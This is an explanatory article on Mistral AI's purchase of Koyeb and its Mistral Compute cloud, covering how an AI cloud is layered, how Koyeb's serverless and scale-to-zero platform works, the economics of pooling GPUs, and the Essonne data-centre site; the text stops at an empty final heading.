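# Mistral AI's purchase of Koyeb and its attempt to build a European AI cloud

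## What an AI cloud consists of, and what Mistral sold before it had one

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. In February 2026 it agreed to buy Koyeb, a small Paris company whose software lets customers run applications without managing servers. Mistral wanted that software for Mistral Compute, the cloud service it had announced in June 2025. A cloud is a set of computers that customers rent over a network. An AI cloud consists mainly of the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Until 2025 Mistral rented computing from other companies' clouds.

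Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. It became known for what Staley, in *What is Mistral AI?*, calls open-weight models. Mistral publishes these models' parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and alter them and run the models on their own machines. Fortune (2025) reported that Mistral had raised €600 million in 2024, at a valuation of almost €6 billion. But its annualised revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled to a full year) was only about $20 million in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, which cites figures Mensch gave the Financial Times.

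### What Mistral sold

Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) introduced the company's first paid service, which gave customers access to models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Customers sent text and got text back. Two of the three text services used models that anybody could already download, so customers were paying Mistral to run those models for them. The third used a stronger prototype that Mistral had not released.

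Mistral also made money from licences. According to IBM's *What is Mistral AI?*, anyone could use and modify Mistral Large 2, one of its large models, for non-commercial purposes, but a business needed a commercial licence from Mistral or access through a partner such as IBM.

Mistral then added software for companies. *Introducing Le Chat Enterprise* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes an assistant that searches a firm's documents and automates routine tasks, with Mistral's engineers available to help set it up. Customers could install it on their own hardware (on-premises), run it in their own cloud account, or have Mistral host it. The underlying model, Mistral Medium 3, was not open-weight, but *Medium is the new large* (Willison, 2025) points out that customers could still host it themselves on four or more processors. A company with Mistral's permission and the hardware could therefore keep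 its data on-premises without open weights.

Mistral did much of its selling through far larger firms. Google Cloud (2023) announced a non-exclusive agreement for Mistral to build its models on Google's machines and distribute them there. Two months later, Microsoft promised computing capacity for training and running Mistral's main models, and added the models to the catalogue of Azure, its cloud. Azure customers could pay for them with money they had already committed to spend with Microsoft, so Mistral did not have to negotiate separately with every purchasing department.

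More than a year after Mistral AI announced its own cloud, the company's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) stated that most customers still ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments.

### The layers, from the ground up

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the processors that Mistral buys. His *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026) divides the industry into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. This division is fair, but it groups the software between the chips and the models under "infrastructure", and that software is what Mistral bought from Koyeb. A finer division has six layers.

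The bottom layer of an AI cloud is a building with a grid connection and cooling. Operators state its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) because the electricity supply limits how many machines it can hold.

**GPUs and network.** Most AI models are trained and run on GPUs, processors that perform many small calculations at once. In the generation that dominated in 2024, each server held eight GPUs. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the cost of one server at $283,000 to $318,000, including its share of the network but not storage. The servers need three separate networks: an ordinary one to the internet and stored data, a much faster one for exchanging results between GPUs, and a small one for monitoring the equipment.

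A provider can rent out a whole physical server, known as bare metal. Or it can install virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that run on the physical one. Patel and Nishball lean towards virtual machines because GPU servers break often, and the operator can quickly start a replacement virtual machine on a spare server.

**Orchestration software** decides which job runs on which machine and restarts the job when something fails. Patel and Nishball estimated that 70% of customers who rented GPU clusters wanted the scheduler SLURM ready to use, and another 20% wanted Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages applications packaged with the files they need. A customer who has to install SLURM may lose a day or two while paying for an idle cluster.

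With **serverless services**, the customer supplies only code or a model, and the provider starts, scales and stops the servers. This was Koyeb's business.

**Model access.** The provider runs a trained model and charges customers to use it through an API. Running a trained model is called inference.

**Applications.** At the top are the products that people actually use, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant.

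Older cloud terms divide the same stack into three broader layers. The *Glossary* from the UK Competition and Markets Authority's inquiry into cloud services defines infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as access to raw computing, storage and networking. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds an environment for building and running applications, and software as a service (SaaS) is the finished application. Serverless products usually count as PaaS.

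### One question to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank built a chatbot on Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and a customer asked it whether her card would work in Japan.

The application receives the question. The bank may have written this program itself, or it may pay a software firm a subscription for it. The program adds the bank's instructions and some passages from the card's terms, so a ten-word question grows to perhaps 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It sends these to the model's API, which charges by the token. Willison gives the launch price as $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. For a 300-token answer, the bank owes about $0.0014, or $1,400 for a million such questions.

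The bank pays that money to Mistral if it uses La Plateforme. It could instead use Medium 3 through Amazon's SageMaker, where The Decoder reported that the model was on sale from the start. The bank would then be Amazon's customer, and Amazon would settle with Mistral.

Below the API, serverless software (if the operator has any) checks that a copy of the model is running and starts more copies when many people ask at once. Orchestration software finds a machine to run each copy. The company that operates the cloud normally runs both kinds of software, and the bank isn't billed separately for them because the price of the tokens has to cover them. A group of GPUs then produces the answer one token at a time. In 2025 those GPUs would have belonged to a cloud company that had bought them from Nvidia and rented them to Mistral. The building might belong to the same cloud company or to a specialist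 landlord, and one of them pays the electricity supplier. The answer returns through the same software to the customer's screen.

Out of the $0.0014 it receives, Mistral has to pay for everything the model runs on, as well as its researchers and the cost of training the model. If the bank instead runs Medium 3 on its own GPUs, it pays Mistral for the right to use the model and pays others for the hardware and power. Mistral then doesn't have to rent machines, but it earns nothing from the computing, however much the chatbot is used.

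### Who sells which layers

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They sell every layer from raw computing upwards, along with databases, storage and hundreds of other services that have little to do with AI. In its *Summary of final decision* (2025), the UK regulator estimated that Microsoft and AWS each held 30–40% of the market for raw cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and that Google, in third place, had 5–10%.

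A neocloud is a newer, narrower kind of cloud provider that mainly rents out GPUs. It usually provides orchestration too, and sometimes more, but generally leaves building models to its customers. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale among the leading neoclouds and puts the sector's 2025 revenue at over $25 billion. Synergy places OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate category of companies that offer cloud-like access to their own models. Mistral was a small member of that category before June 2025.

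A full-stack provider sells models, the software to run them and the computing capacity they need. Mistral now calls itself full-stack, and its *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* lists models, developer tools, applications and compute. A hyperscaler can also be full-stack, as Google is, since it makes its own models. The companies also rent from one another. Microsoft builds its own data centres, but Patel and Nishball put its spending with neoclouds at around $200 million a month in 2024.

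### Why a model developer might want its own machines

Renting had served Mistral well. Its chief technology officer, Lacroix, says in CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds* that Mistral's models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure" and that without it the company would have lost at least a few months. This is a supplier's marketing, and it is unclear from the quotation which models he means. Microsoft had also promised capacity for training, so he may well mean only some of them. Still, Mistral had signed its first contract with CoreWeave in 2023 and repeatedly returned for newer generations of Nvidia hardware.

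Mistral AI also relied on other companies' data centres to serve customers. In April 2025 it told API users that its servers were in Sweden, where it had no data centre of its own. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that Mistral had changed its data-processing agreement that February to add the United States. The agreement had previously placed the personal data that Mistral handled only on Google's cloud in Ireland. The change was awkward because customers often choose Mistral to keep their data close. A developer that owns its servers can decide where they are and who operates them.

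Mistral was also worried about supply. When it announced its cloud in *Mistral Compute* (2025), it complained from experience that GPU hardware was "expensive and scarce" and the tools for using it "patchy". A company that rents GPUs has to compete with richer customers for capacity, and can't promise its own customers more than its supplier has promised it. Owning the hardware solves only part of this, because Mistral still has to buy the chips from someone, and Lacroix told Gerut (2026), in *Getting control where we can*, that "there is no equivalent in Europe".

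Owning a cloud saves money only if the profit margin a provider would charge is larger than the owner's extra interest and the extra cost of running a smaller, less practised operation. That margin can be large. The UK regulator found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns from cloud services substantially above their cost of capital. But Patel and Nishball observe that hyperscalers also raise money more cheaply than anyone else in the business, while small newcomers pay the most.

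The big clouds' returns are probably also a poor guide to the returns from renting out GPUs. The regulator treated GPU capacity as no substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and found that it had few users, mostly model developers. Mensch has argued that AI is the more profitable business. According to the French Tech Journal, he told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that storage and virtual machines carry low margins. That is hard to reconcile with the regulator's figures for Microsoft and AWS, though it may be true for a newcomer without their scale. Patel and Nishball reported that GPU rental prices were falling in late 2024. A company that rents GPUs can benefit from lower prices when its contract ends, but an owner earns less from hardware it has already paid for.

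At Patel and Nishball's lower figure, a modest cluster of 1,024 GPUs costs about $36 million excluding storage, and the owner pays before it has any customers. The UK regulator regards most such spending as sunk, meaning a company that gives up cannot recover it. If the company borrowed the money, it must make repayments whether or not the machines are in use.

Idle time hurts a GPU cloud's finances most. If an eight-GPU server costs $283,000 and is assumed to last four years, each GPU costs about $1 an hour when it works around the clock. If it stands idle half the time, each useful hour costs $2, before interest, electricity and staff. A bank's customers mostly ask their questions during the day, so a cloud that served only chatbots would have many idle GPUs at night. Unlike a company that only rents out GPUs, Mistral always has its own models to train. The Decoder reported that by February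 2026 it was using the same chips for customers by day and for training at night.

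## 2020 to early 2026: Koyeb and how its serverless platform works

Koyeb's software shuts an application down when nobody is using it and starts it again at the next request. The company did not start with this product or with AI. Yann Léger, Edouard Bonlieu and Bastien Chatelard founded it after working at Scaleway, a French cloud provider. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists Léger as a former managing director of Scaleway, Chatelard as a former head of research and development, and Bonlieu as a former vice president of product marketing.

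The best date for Koyeb's founding is 2019, though published accounts also give 2020 and 2021. The founders wrote in an early post on Koyeb's blog that they started in 2019, and Plushcap's *54 Hacker News submissions for Koyeb* includes a September 2019 post that presented the company as "A Global Cloud Storage Platform". In 2020, Koyeb opened a data-processing product to early users and raised its first outside money. SiliconANGLE's *French serverless platform startup Koyeb raises $7M* (2023) gives 2020 as the starting year, while ITdaily's *Mistral AI expands AI infrastructure with acquisition of Koyeb* gives 2021. The 2021 date probably comes from the announcement of the Mistral deal, where Koyeb (2026) wrote: "In 2021, we set out to build the next-generation of cloud infrastructure." Koyeb rebuilt its platform that year to run applications of any kind.

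Koyeb (2020) announced a first funding round of €1.4 million that October, led by the venture fund ISAI. The investors included Xavier Niel, the majority owner of Scaleway's parent company. A second round in November 2023, led by the venture firm Serena, raised $7 million. Welcome to the Jungle puts the first round at $1.6 million, for a total of $8.6 million. At the prices Patel and Nishball gave for 2024, all of that would have bought about 30 GPU servers. Koyeb rented its servers instead and focused on software. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026) put the team at 16 people.

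### What "multicloud" meant

Koyeb's first product processed files in steps that customers could chain together, such as one that shrank images and another that recognised what was in them. *Koyeb raises €1.4 million to build the next generation multi-cloud provider* (2020), published by Station F, the start-up campus whose Founders Program Koyeb had joined, explained that using several clouds was useful because one provider might be better at recognising images and another at detecting emotion in a voice. Customers could combine such services in one workflow and keep the files with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Scaleway or several others. Multicloud therefore meant that a single job could run across several providers that the customer chose. The product had just over 100 users in its early-access phase.

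On its later platform, Koyeb runs each customer's application on machines it rents in the location the customer picks. Koyeb (2021) called itself "a cloud service provider on top of other cloud service providers". Koyeb's *Data Processing Agreement* (2021), which was still on its website after the Mistral announcement, lists Equinix Metal, IBM Cloud, Scaleway and AWS as the suppliers of the rented machines, with Google Cloud in Belgium hosting Koyeb's own control software. Three of the four suppliers are American, so buying from a French company did not guarantee European-owned hardware.

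Koyeb picks the supplier, except that business customers have been able to ask for AWS since June 2024. Koyeb's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its main locations can run on any provider, and that large customers can arrange to run the platform on their own premises. Software that already runs on several companies' machines should be easier to move to a buyer's own data centre than software written for one cloud, though no published account shows how much work such a move takes.

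### From code to a running application

Developers can deploy a program on Koyeb by connecting a repository on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, or by uploading a folder from their computer. They can also supply a finished container image, which packages a program with the files it needs. If Koyeb receives only code, a tool called a buildpack detects the programming language, installs the necessary libraries and assembles the image. Developers who want more control can write the build instructions themselves in a Dockerfile. Once a GitHub repository is connected, every change to the production version triggers a new build and deployment.

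The request then goes to the control plane, the part of the platform that receives customers' instructions and decides how to carry them out. The applications run on separate servers, called the data plane. Koyeb first used Kubernetes for both. In 2021 it moved customers' applications to Nomad, a simpler orchestration program. It kept Kubernetes for the control plane so that Koyeb's controls would not depend on Koyeb itself. Koyeb said Kubernetes had been using 10–25% of the memory on each server, while the new design used about 100 megabytes. Kubernetes also needed a complete cluster in every data centre and an upgrade every two months.

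Nomad places the application on a server in the chosen region. Koyeb rents these servers as bare metal and divides each one among several customers. Ordinary containers on the same server would share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let one customer's program reach another's. Koyeb avoids this by starting each container inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system.

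Koyeb originally made its microVMs with Firecracker, software from AWS. Firecracker could not give a virtual machine direct access to a GPU, so Koyeb had to replace it. Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero* (2025) describes the move to Cloud Hypervisor, with a layer called Kata Containers on top. Kata lets Nomad handle a virtual machine as though it were a container, and lets Koyeb replace the virtual-machine software again without rebuilding everything above it.

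Koyeb then connects the application to the network by running a small program, called a proxy, beside each copy. The proxy encrypts the copy's traffic and directs it to the right place, so a customer's applications can reach one another privately, including across regions. Requests from the public enter through a set of entry points close to users, which Koyeb's *Regions* calls a Global Edge Network, and travel to the nearest location where the application is running. SiliconANGLE reported that Koyeb can send traffic elsewhere if a data centre fails, though this presumably helps only customers who have deployed in more than one location.

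Koyeb's home page advertised both "10 Regions / 3 Continents" and "50+ locations". The 10 regions were the data centres where customers' applications ran, and the larger number appears to include the edge network. Only six of the 10 were core regions: Frankfurt, Paris, Washington, Singapore, Tokyo and an AWS site in Virginia. The other four were still in preview.

### The choice of chips

Koyeb added AI hardware fairly late, offering GPUs to selected customers in April 2024 and to the public in June (Koyeb, 2024). By early 2026, its GPU options ranged from a small Nvidia card at $0.50 an hour to a group of eight Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs at $24 an hour.

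Koyeb also tried chips from companies other than Nvidia. In February 2025 it introduced instances with Tenstorrent accelerators. Its site listed them with one or four accelerators at a price of zero, which suggests a trial more than a business. Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs* still mentioned Tenstorrent in early 2026, but every accelerator in Koyeb's *Pricing Calculator* that spring was Nvidia's. The home page also promised hardware from AMD and Intel, but both companies make ordinary processors too, so this is weak evidence that Koyeb had their AI chips to rent.

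### Scaling with traffic

When more people use the chatbot, one copy may not be enough. Customers set targets for up to five measures: processor use, memory use, requests per second, open connections and response time. Koyeb's autoscaler works out how many copies each target requires and runs the largest of those numbers. For memory and requests, the calculation is

copies needed = total load ÷ target load per copy, rounded up.

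Koyeb's *Run & Scale* gives the example of a service with three copies, each using 80% of its memory and receiving 1,000 requests a second. The customer wants each copy to use at most 50% of its memory and receive at most 500 requests a second. The memory limit requires five copies (3 × 80 ÷ 50 = 4.8, rounded up), and the request limit requires six (3 × 1,000 ÷ 500). The service reaches six copies in two steps, because the autoscaler reacts to memory immediately but averages requests over five minutes.

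The autoscaler adds all the copies it needs at once but removes them at roughly one a minute. The slow removal leaves some capacity unused after a spike, but it protects the remaining copies from a sudden load. If a customer sets the minimum to zero, the autoscaler can also remove the last copy, which is called scale-to-zero.

### Going to sleep and waking up

According to Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero* documentation, an application goes to sleep after a set period with no internet traffic, open connections or new deployments. The period is five minutes by default, and customers on higher plans can lengthen it.

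Koyeb has two kinds of sleep, Deep Sleep and Light Sleep. In Deep Sleep, Koyeb removes the virtual machine, and creating a new one takes one to five seconds. Light Sleep, introduced in August 2025, saves the machine's complete state to disk, including the program's memory. Restoring it takes around 200 milliseconds, by Koyeb's own measurement. Light Sleep was free during its public preview, but Koyeb planned to charge 15% of the normal price for it later (Koyeb, 2025).

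To detect idle applications, a small program in each server's operating system counts the packets of data arriving for every application. Koyeb marks health checks, the regular test messages that confirm an application is working, so that the counter skips them. Otherwise, no application would ever look idle. When the count stops rising for long enough, another program saves the application's virtual machine to disk and pauses it.

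Once an application is asleep, health checks cause the opposite problem, because it can't respond to them and Nomad restarts applications that don't respond. Koyeb therefore redirects the checks to a dummy server that always returns a healthy response.

When a real request arrives, the same counting program triggers the wake-up. The first packet gets no reply, but TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, resends unanswered packets, and the application should be running by the next attempt. TCP normally waits about a second before its first retry on a new connection, so some visitors will wait longer than 200 milliseconds unless Koyeb has shortened that delay.

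### Why GPU models wake slowly

The 200-millisecond figure applies to CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary programs. Koyeb's engineers wrote in August 2025 that they had not yet extended snapshots to GPUs, because that requires saving the GPU's memory too, which not all hardware supports. Koyeb's marketing page *AI Inference* nevertheless advertised "sub 200ms cold-start" without mentioning CPUs, and SiliconANGLE applied the figure to "workloads" in general when it covered the purchase. Readers of either would greatly underestimate how long a sleeping language model takes to respond.

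A GPU application can still scale to zero. But when it wakes, the server has to fetch the container image, start the program, read the model's parameters from storage into ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU. Loading a large model can take many minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer*. The 70-billion-parameter model it uses takes up 141 gigabytes, which would take about 70 seconds to read even at a steady two gigabytes a second.

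Runpod, a competitor of Koyeb, found that a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, took 324 seconds to start on two H200s on its own service. Changing four software settings cut this to 91 seconds, which is still a long wait for someone using a chatbot. Koyeb's times may differ, but the steps are much the same on any cloud, and starting in milliseconds would need the kind of GPU snapshot that Koyeb was still developing.

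### What two busy hours a day cost

In November 2025, Koyeb cut the price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, from $3.30 to $2.50 an hour, billed by the second (Koyeb, 2025). At the new price, running a model on one H100 all the time costs $60 a day, or $1,800 for 30 days. If the model is busy for only two hours a day and the customer could pay for that time alone, the 30-day cost would be $150.

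The actual bill falls between those figures and depends on how the two hours are spread out, because Koyeb keeps the GPU running for five minutes after the last request and charges for them.

| How the model is used | GPU hours billed per day | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 24 | $1,800 |
| Scale-to-zero, one block of two hours | 2.08 | $156 |
| Scale-to-zero, five minutes of work every hour | 4 | $300 |
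| Scale-to-zero, 20 seconds of work every four minutes | 24 | $1,800 |

In the last case the model is idle 92% of the time and never gets to sleep.

The table leaves out loading time. If the model takes five minutes to load and Koyeb bills for that time, the hourly pattern costs $450 instead of $300. That is still a quarter of the price of leaving the GPU on, but it means a five-minute wait 24 times a day. This may be fine for a program that summarises documents in the background. It would be too slow for the bank's chatbot in the previous section, and the bank would do better to keep one copy running during the day and let the model shut down when idle at night.

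### The owner's side

With scale-to-zero, the customer stops paying for an idle GPU, but the provider still has to pay for it. Koyeb's suppliers were unlikely to lower the rent when an application went idle. The provider can reduce this cost only by giving the GPU to another customer.

Suppose ten customers each need one GPU for two hours a day. With dedicated machines, the owner needs ten GPUs, each idle for 22 hours. Now suppose they share a pool and their busy times are independent of one another. Each customer is busy one-twelfth of the time, so the chance that exactly *k* of the ten are busy at a given moment is

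C(10, *k*) × (1/12)^*k* × (11/12)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* customers from ten. More than three are busy 0.7% of the time, or about ten minutes a day. More than four are busy 0.07% of the time, or about one minute a day. Four GPUs can therefore do the work of ten, if the customers will put up with an occasional wait.

That saves 60% of the hardware, but the owner may still lose money. At the earlier estimate of about $1 an hour for a GPU's hardware and Koyeb's price of $2.50 for an H100, and counting only the busy hours as revenue, the daily figures are:

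| Customers | Dedicated GPUs | Pooled GPUs | Share of time the pool is busy | Hardware cost of the pool | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 21% | $96 | $50 |
| 100 | 100 | 18 | 46% | $432 | $500 |

The larger pool keeps shortages equally rare with fewer GPUs per customer, because the random peaks of 100 customers even out better than those of ten. At these prices a pool has to be busy 40% of the time to pay for its hardware, and the small one is busy far less than that. A provider in that position has to find more customers, charge more per hour or run other work on the idle machines. Mistral can use them for its own training, so this kind of software is probably worth more to it than it was to Koyeb.

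The assumption that customers are busy at independent times is optimistic. Ten French companies whose staff all start asking questions at ten in the morning need close to ten GPUs, however good the software is. Customers in different time zones would help, but Koyeb runs a separate Nomad cluster in each region (Koyeb, 2024) and promises to keep customers' data in the region they choose. An idle GPU in Singapore can't serve a customer who has chosen Frankfurt. Slow loading also makes pooling less efficient, since a GPU that spends five minutes loading another customer's model does no paid inference in that time.

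### Sandboxes and tools for AI agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often by writing and running code. Nobody has checked that code before it runs, so it should run where it cannot damage other programs or read their data. In November 2025 Koyeb introduced sandboxes, which are isolated environments for such code. It had noticed that some customers were already running AI-generated code on its platform and were each writing similar tools to manage it.

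A developer's program creates a sandbox with a single command, copies files into it, runs the code, reads the result and deletes the sandbox. Each sandbox runs in the same kind of microVM that isolates any other Koyeb application, and developers can choose a CPU or GPU. The smallest sandbox costs $0.000001 a second, so running 1,000 of them for ten minutes each would cost 60 cents.

Koyeb's technology is better suited to sandboxes than to large models. An agent may need an environment for a few seconds or minutes, many times a day, and most of the code runs well on a CPU. Fast starts are realistic because a sandbox doesn't have to load a large set of parameters.

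Agents also need access to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by the American AI developer Anthropic, is a standard way to provide it. An MCP server is a program that gives an AI application particular abilities, such as searching a company's database. Koyeb (2025) published instructions in May 2025 for hosting these servers on its platform. Koyeb treats an MCP server like any other small web application, so one that may go unused for hours can sleep between uses. Developers have to choose the connection carefully, because an open connection keeps an application awake, and requests using HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, could not wake a sleeping one.

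### Long training runs

Training a large model is nearly the opposite of the work Koyeb built its platform for. A training run keeps its GPUs busy day and night for weeks, so there is no idle time for scale-to-zero to eliminate. If that setting were switched on, the platform would shut the job down after five minutes, because it measures activity by incoming traffic and a training run receives no requests from the internet.

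Customers can avoid this by keeping at least one copy running. Koyeb also sold GPUs for fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model with a modest amount of extra training, and one customer quoted on its home page used the service for both training and inference. But Koyeb's largest instance had eight GPUs, and training a large model takes hundreds or thousands. Its platform also did not use SLURM, the scheduler that most renters of large GPU clusters want.

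## June 2025 to January 2026: Mistral Compute is announced and installed

Mistral first planned to use its own hardware for training, the work that suited Koyeb's platform least. In February 2025, four months before it announced a cloud, Mistral said it would open its first data centre in France. *French data center firm Eclairion raises €50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster*, an article in the data-centre trade magazine DCD, called the planned machines a training cluster. Neither DCD nor the company hired to build the cluster mentioned renting it to anyone else. By June, the same site and number of GPUs had become the first phase of Mistral Compute.

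### The site in Essonne

The site is in Bruyères-le-Châtel, a commune of just over 3,000 people in Essonne, south of Paris. Eclairion, a French company founded in 2021, builds data centres there from containers. DCD's *Vive la révolution* (2025) traces the deal to summer 2024, when the French government approached data-centre companies to keep Mistral's computing from going elsewhere in Europe. Charles Huot, Eclairion's head of development, told the magazine that no other company in France could find 40 MW in 2025.

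Eclairion had built four steel platforms, and Mistral was to take two of them. They would hold 66 containers drawing 600 kilowatts each, or 39.6 megawatts in all. When DCD visited, the platforms were still empty. Workers were digging up tarmac underneath because the transformers for the new GPUs were 30 centimetres bigger than older ones and would not otherwise have fitted. Eclairion expected the GPUs in June and planned to have the data centre running by the end of the year.

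Eclairion expected its site to reach 100 MW by 2027, but Mistral, which had 40 MW, would not necessarily get the rest. Huot said Eclairion already had a queue of customers for the other 60 MW. ActuIA's *Mistral AI and Nvidia towards a sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe* nonetheless said Mistral's share could grow to 100 MW in the long term.

Eclairion provided the site and the power. Fluidstack, a cloud company that started at Oxford University in 2017 and already had Mistral as a customer, was responsible for the cluster. Fluidstack (2025) announced in March that it would build Mistral a cluster of 18,000 GPUs, with the first part running by the summer. It specialises in running clusters in other companies' buildings. In a later announcement, Fluidstack (2025) repeated a description of itself as "the hired gun" that customers bring in to get first-class service out of a mediocre data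 centre. This would have suited Mistral, which had never operated a large cluster.

DCD's longer article names Scaleway, the Koyeb founders' former employer, as the hardware provider instead. This is probably a mistake, because DCD's February report named Fluidstack. Bloomberg also named Fluidstack when it reported in March 2026 that the company had left the project, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026).

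### What Mistral announced on 11 June

According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the company approved the idea of a cloud in April 2025 and began buying equipment that month. It announced the cloud two months later.

Mistral AI promised a "private, integrated stack" of GPUs, orchestration, APIs, products and services. Customers would be able to choose from options ranging from bare-metal servers to a fully managed platform. They could also use Mistral's own training software to build models for a particular region or industry, such as defence or drug discovery. Mistral planned to offer "tens of thousands of GPUs" running on low-carbon electricity.

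Mistral intended to sell to governments, companies and research institutions that wanted an alternative to American or Chinese clouds. It mentioned Europe, the Middle East, Asia and the whole southern hemisphere. It also hoped to attract American and Chinese companies that needed to run AI inside Europe for their customers there. It would keep selling its models through the big American clouds, so it was now competing with some of its distributors.

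The announcement gave no prices, opening date or location, and interested companies had to fill in a form. Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron* reported that Mistral Compute would launch in early 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* said the platform "runs in a data center in Essonne", although according to Mistral's timeline the first racks did not arrive until July.

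### The ten launch partners

Mistral named ten launch partners. Seven were large companies: BNP Paribas (banking), Orange (telecoms), SNCF (railways), Thales (defence electronics), Veolia (water and waste), Schneider Electric (electrical equipment) and SLB (oilfield services). The other three were Mirakl, which makes software for online marketplaces, and Kyutai and Black Forest Labs, which develop AI models.

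It is not clear what any of them had agreed to. Mistral thanked them for their "support" and did not mention contracts. ActuIA described them as among the project's first clients and partners, but Mistral's timeline puts the first external customers in March 2026, nine months after the announcement. Orange was also a potential competitor, since it was building its own AI services on Nvidia hardware.

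Some of the support may have come through the French president. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he had told Emmanuel Macron that Mistral needed the backing of France's largest companies. Macron asked who they were and then phoned them, according to Huang's account in PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership* (2025). Huang did not say which companies Macron called. Still, a bank or railway that lends its name after such a call has not necessarily decided to move its computing, so the list is better evidence of political backing than of demand.

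### On stage in Paris

Huang told that story at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, where he appeared with Macron and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, on the day of the announcement. AFP's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025) reported Mensch's claim that the offering would be "completely independent". He also promised, more narrowly, that customers would no longer rely on "certain of the US providers" for their AI work. He presumably meant the cloud companies, since the chips would come from Nvidia, which is also American.

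Macron called the partnership "historic" and a "game-changer" for French and European sovereignty. He used "sovereignty" to mean being able to choose suppliers, so that Europe would still work with American, Chinese and Korean companies but not depend on them. His office said Europe hosted less than 5% of the world's computing power and consumed 20% of it.

Mensch said he got the idea from business customers who wanted a European provider alongside Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2025* (Schenker, 2025) quotes him describing a progression from training models to building products and then to "managing infrastructure". The written announcement instead traced the idea to Mistral's own difficulties in getting and using GPUs. Both accounts may well be true. Mistral probably had a more practical reason too, since it had already arranged a 40 MW site for its own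 training and outside customers could help pay for it.

### How much hardware 18,000 GPUs is

Nvidia's published figures for the first phase are confusing. Its press release referred to "18,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell systems" (Nvidia, 2025). Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation of GPUs, and a Grace Blackwell unit joins two of them to one ordinary processor, called Grace. Read literally, the figure means 36,000 GPUs. In a blog post published at about the same time, Nvidia gave the number as 18,000 GPUs, a mix of Blackwell and an improved version, Blackwell Ultra.

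The electricity supply shows that the blog post is right. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72 GPUs, and a rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts. For 18,000 GPUs, Mistral would need

18,000 ÷ 72 = 250 racks, and 250 × 120 kW = 30 MW.

That fits a 40 MW site and leaves some power for cooling and other equipment. Twice as many GPUs would need 60 MW, more than Eclairion had.

Even the smaller number was large for Europe. Nvidia said in its blog post that Scaleway had the largest computing capacity of any European cloud, with just over a thousand GPUs of the previous generation. In Britain, the neoclouds Nebius and Nscale were together planning 14,000 Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia also said Mistral would expand to several sites in 2026.

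The same post mentioned two features missing from Mistral's announcement. Customers would be able to run other developers' open models on the platform as well as Mistral's. Mistral also planned to list capacity on DGX Cloud Lepton, an Nvidia marketplace where developers can find GPUs from different cloud companies. This would give Mistral another way to sell unused capacity, though through an American company's marketplace.

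### Campus IA is a separate project

Mistral is also a partner in Campus IA, or Campus AI, a separate and much larger data-centre project. It is easy to confuse with Mistral Compute because Nvidia is a partner in both and they were announced three weeks apart. Campus IA is a joint venture of Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. The partners announced it on 19 May 2025, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). They planned a site near Paris that would eventually reach 1.4 GW, 35 times the size of Mistral's allocation in Essonne. They expected to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open by 2028.

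Campus IA is a separate company, with the four partners as shareholders. Its site is in Fouju, Seine-et-Marne. In January 2026 it signed a contract with RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid. RTE agreed to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, with equipment designed to allow 1.4 GW later (RTE, 2026). The opening date was therefore plausible, but even the second stage would provide only half of the planned 1.4 GW.

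Mistral was going to be both a part-owner and a customer of Campus IA. Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026), which reports a later plan to expand to 3 GW at several sites, says the venture will give Mistral access to computing capacity. But Campus IA's chief executive, Thibaud Desfossés, said in the RTE announcement that the project was meant to serve the big cloud and AI companies generally. The 1.4 GW is therefore not all Mistral's, and none of it could help Mistral Compute in 2025.

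### What arrived, and when

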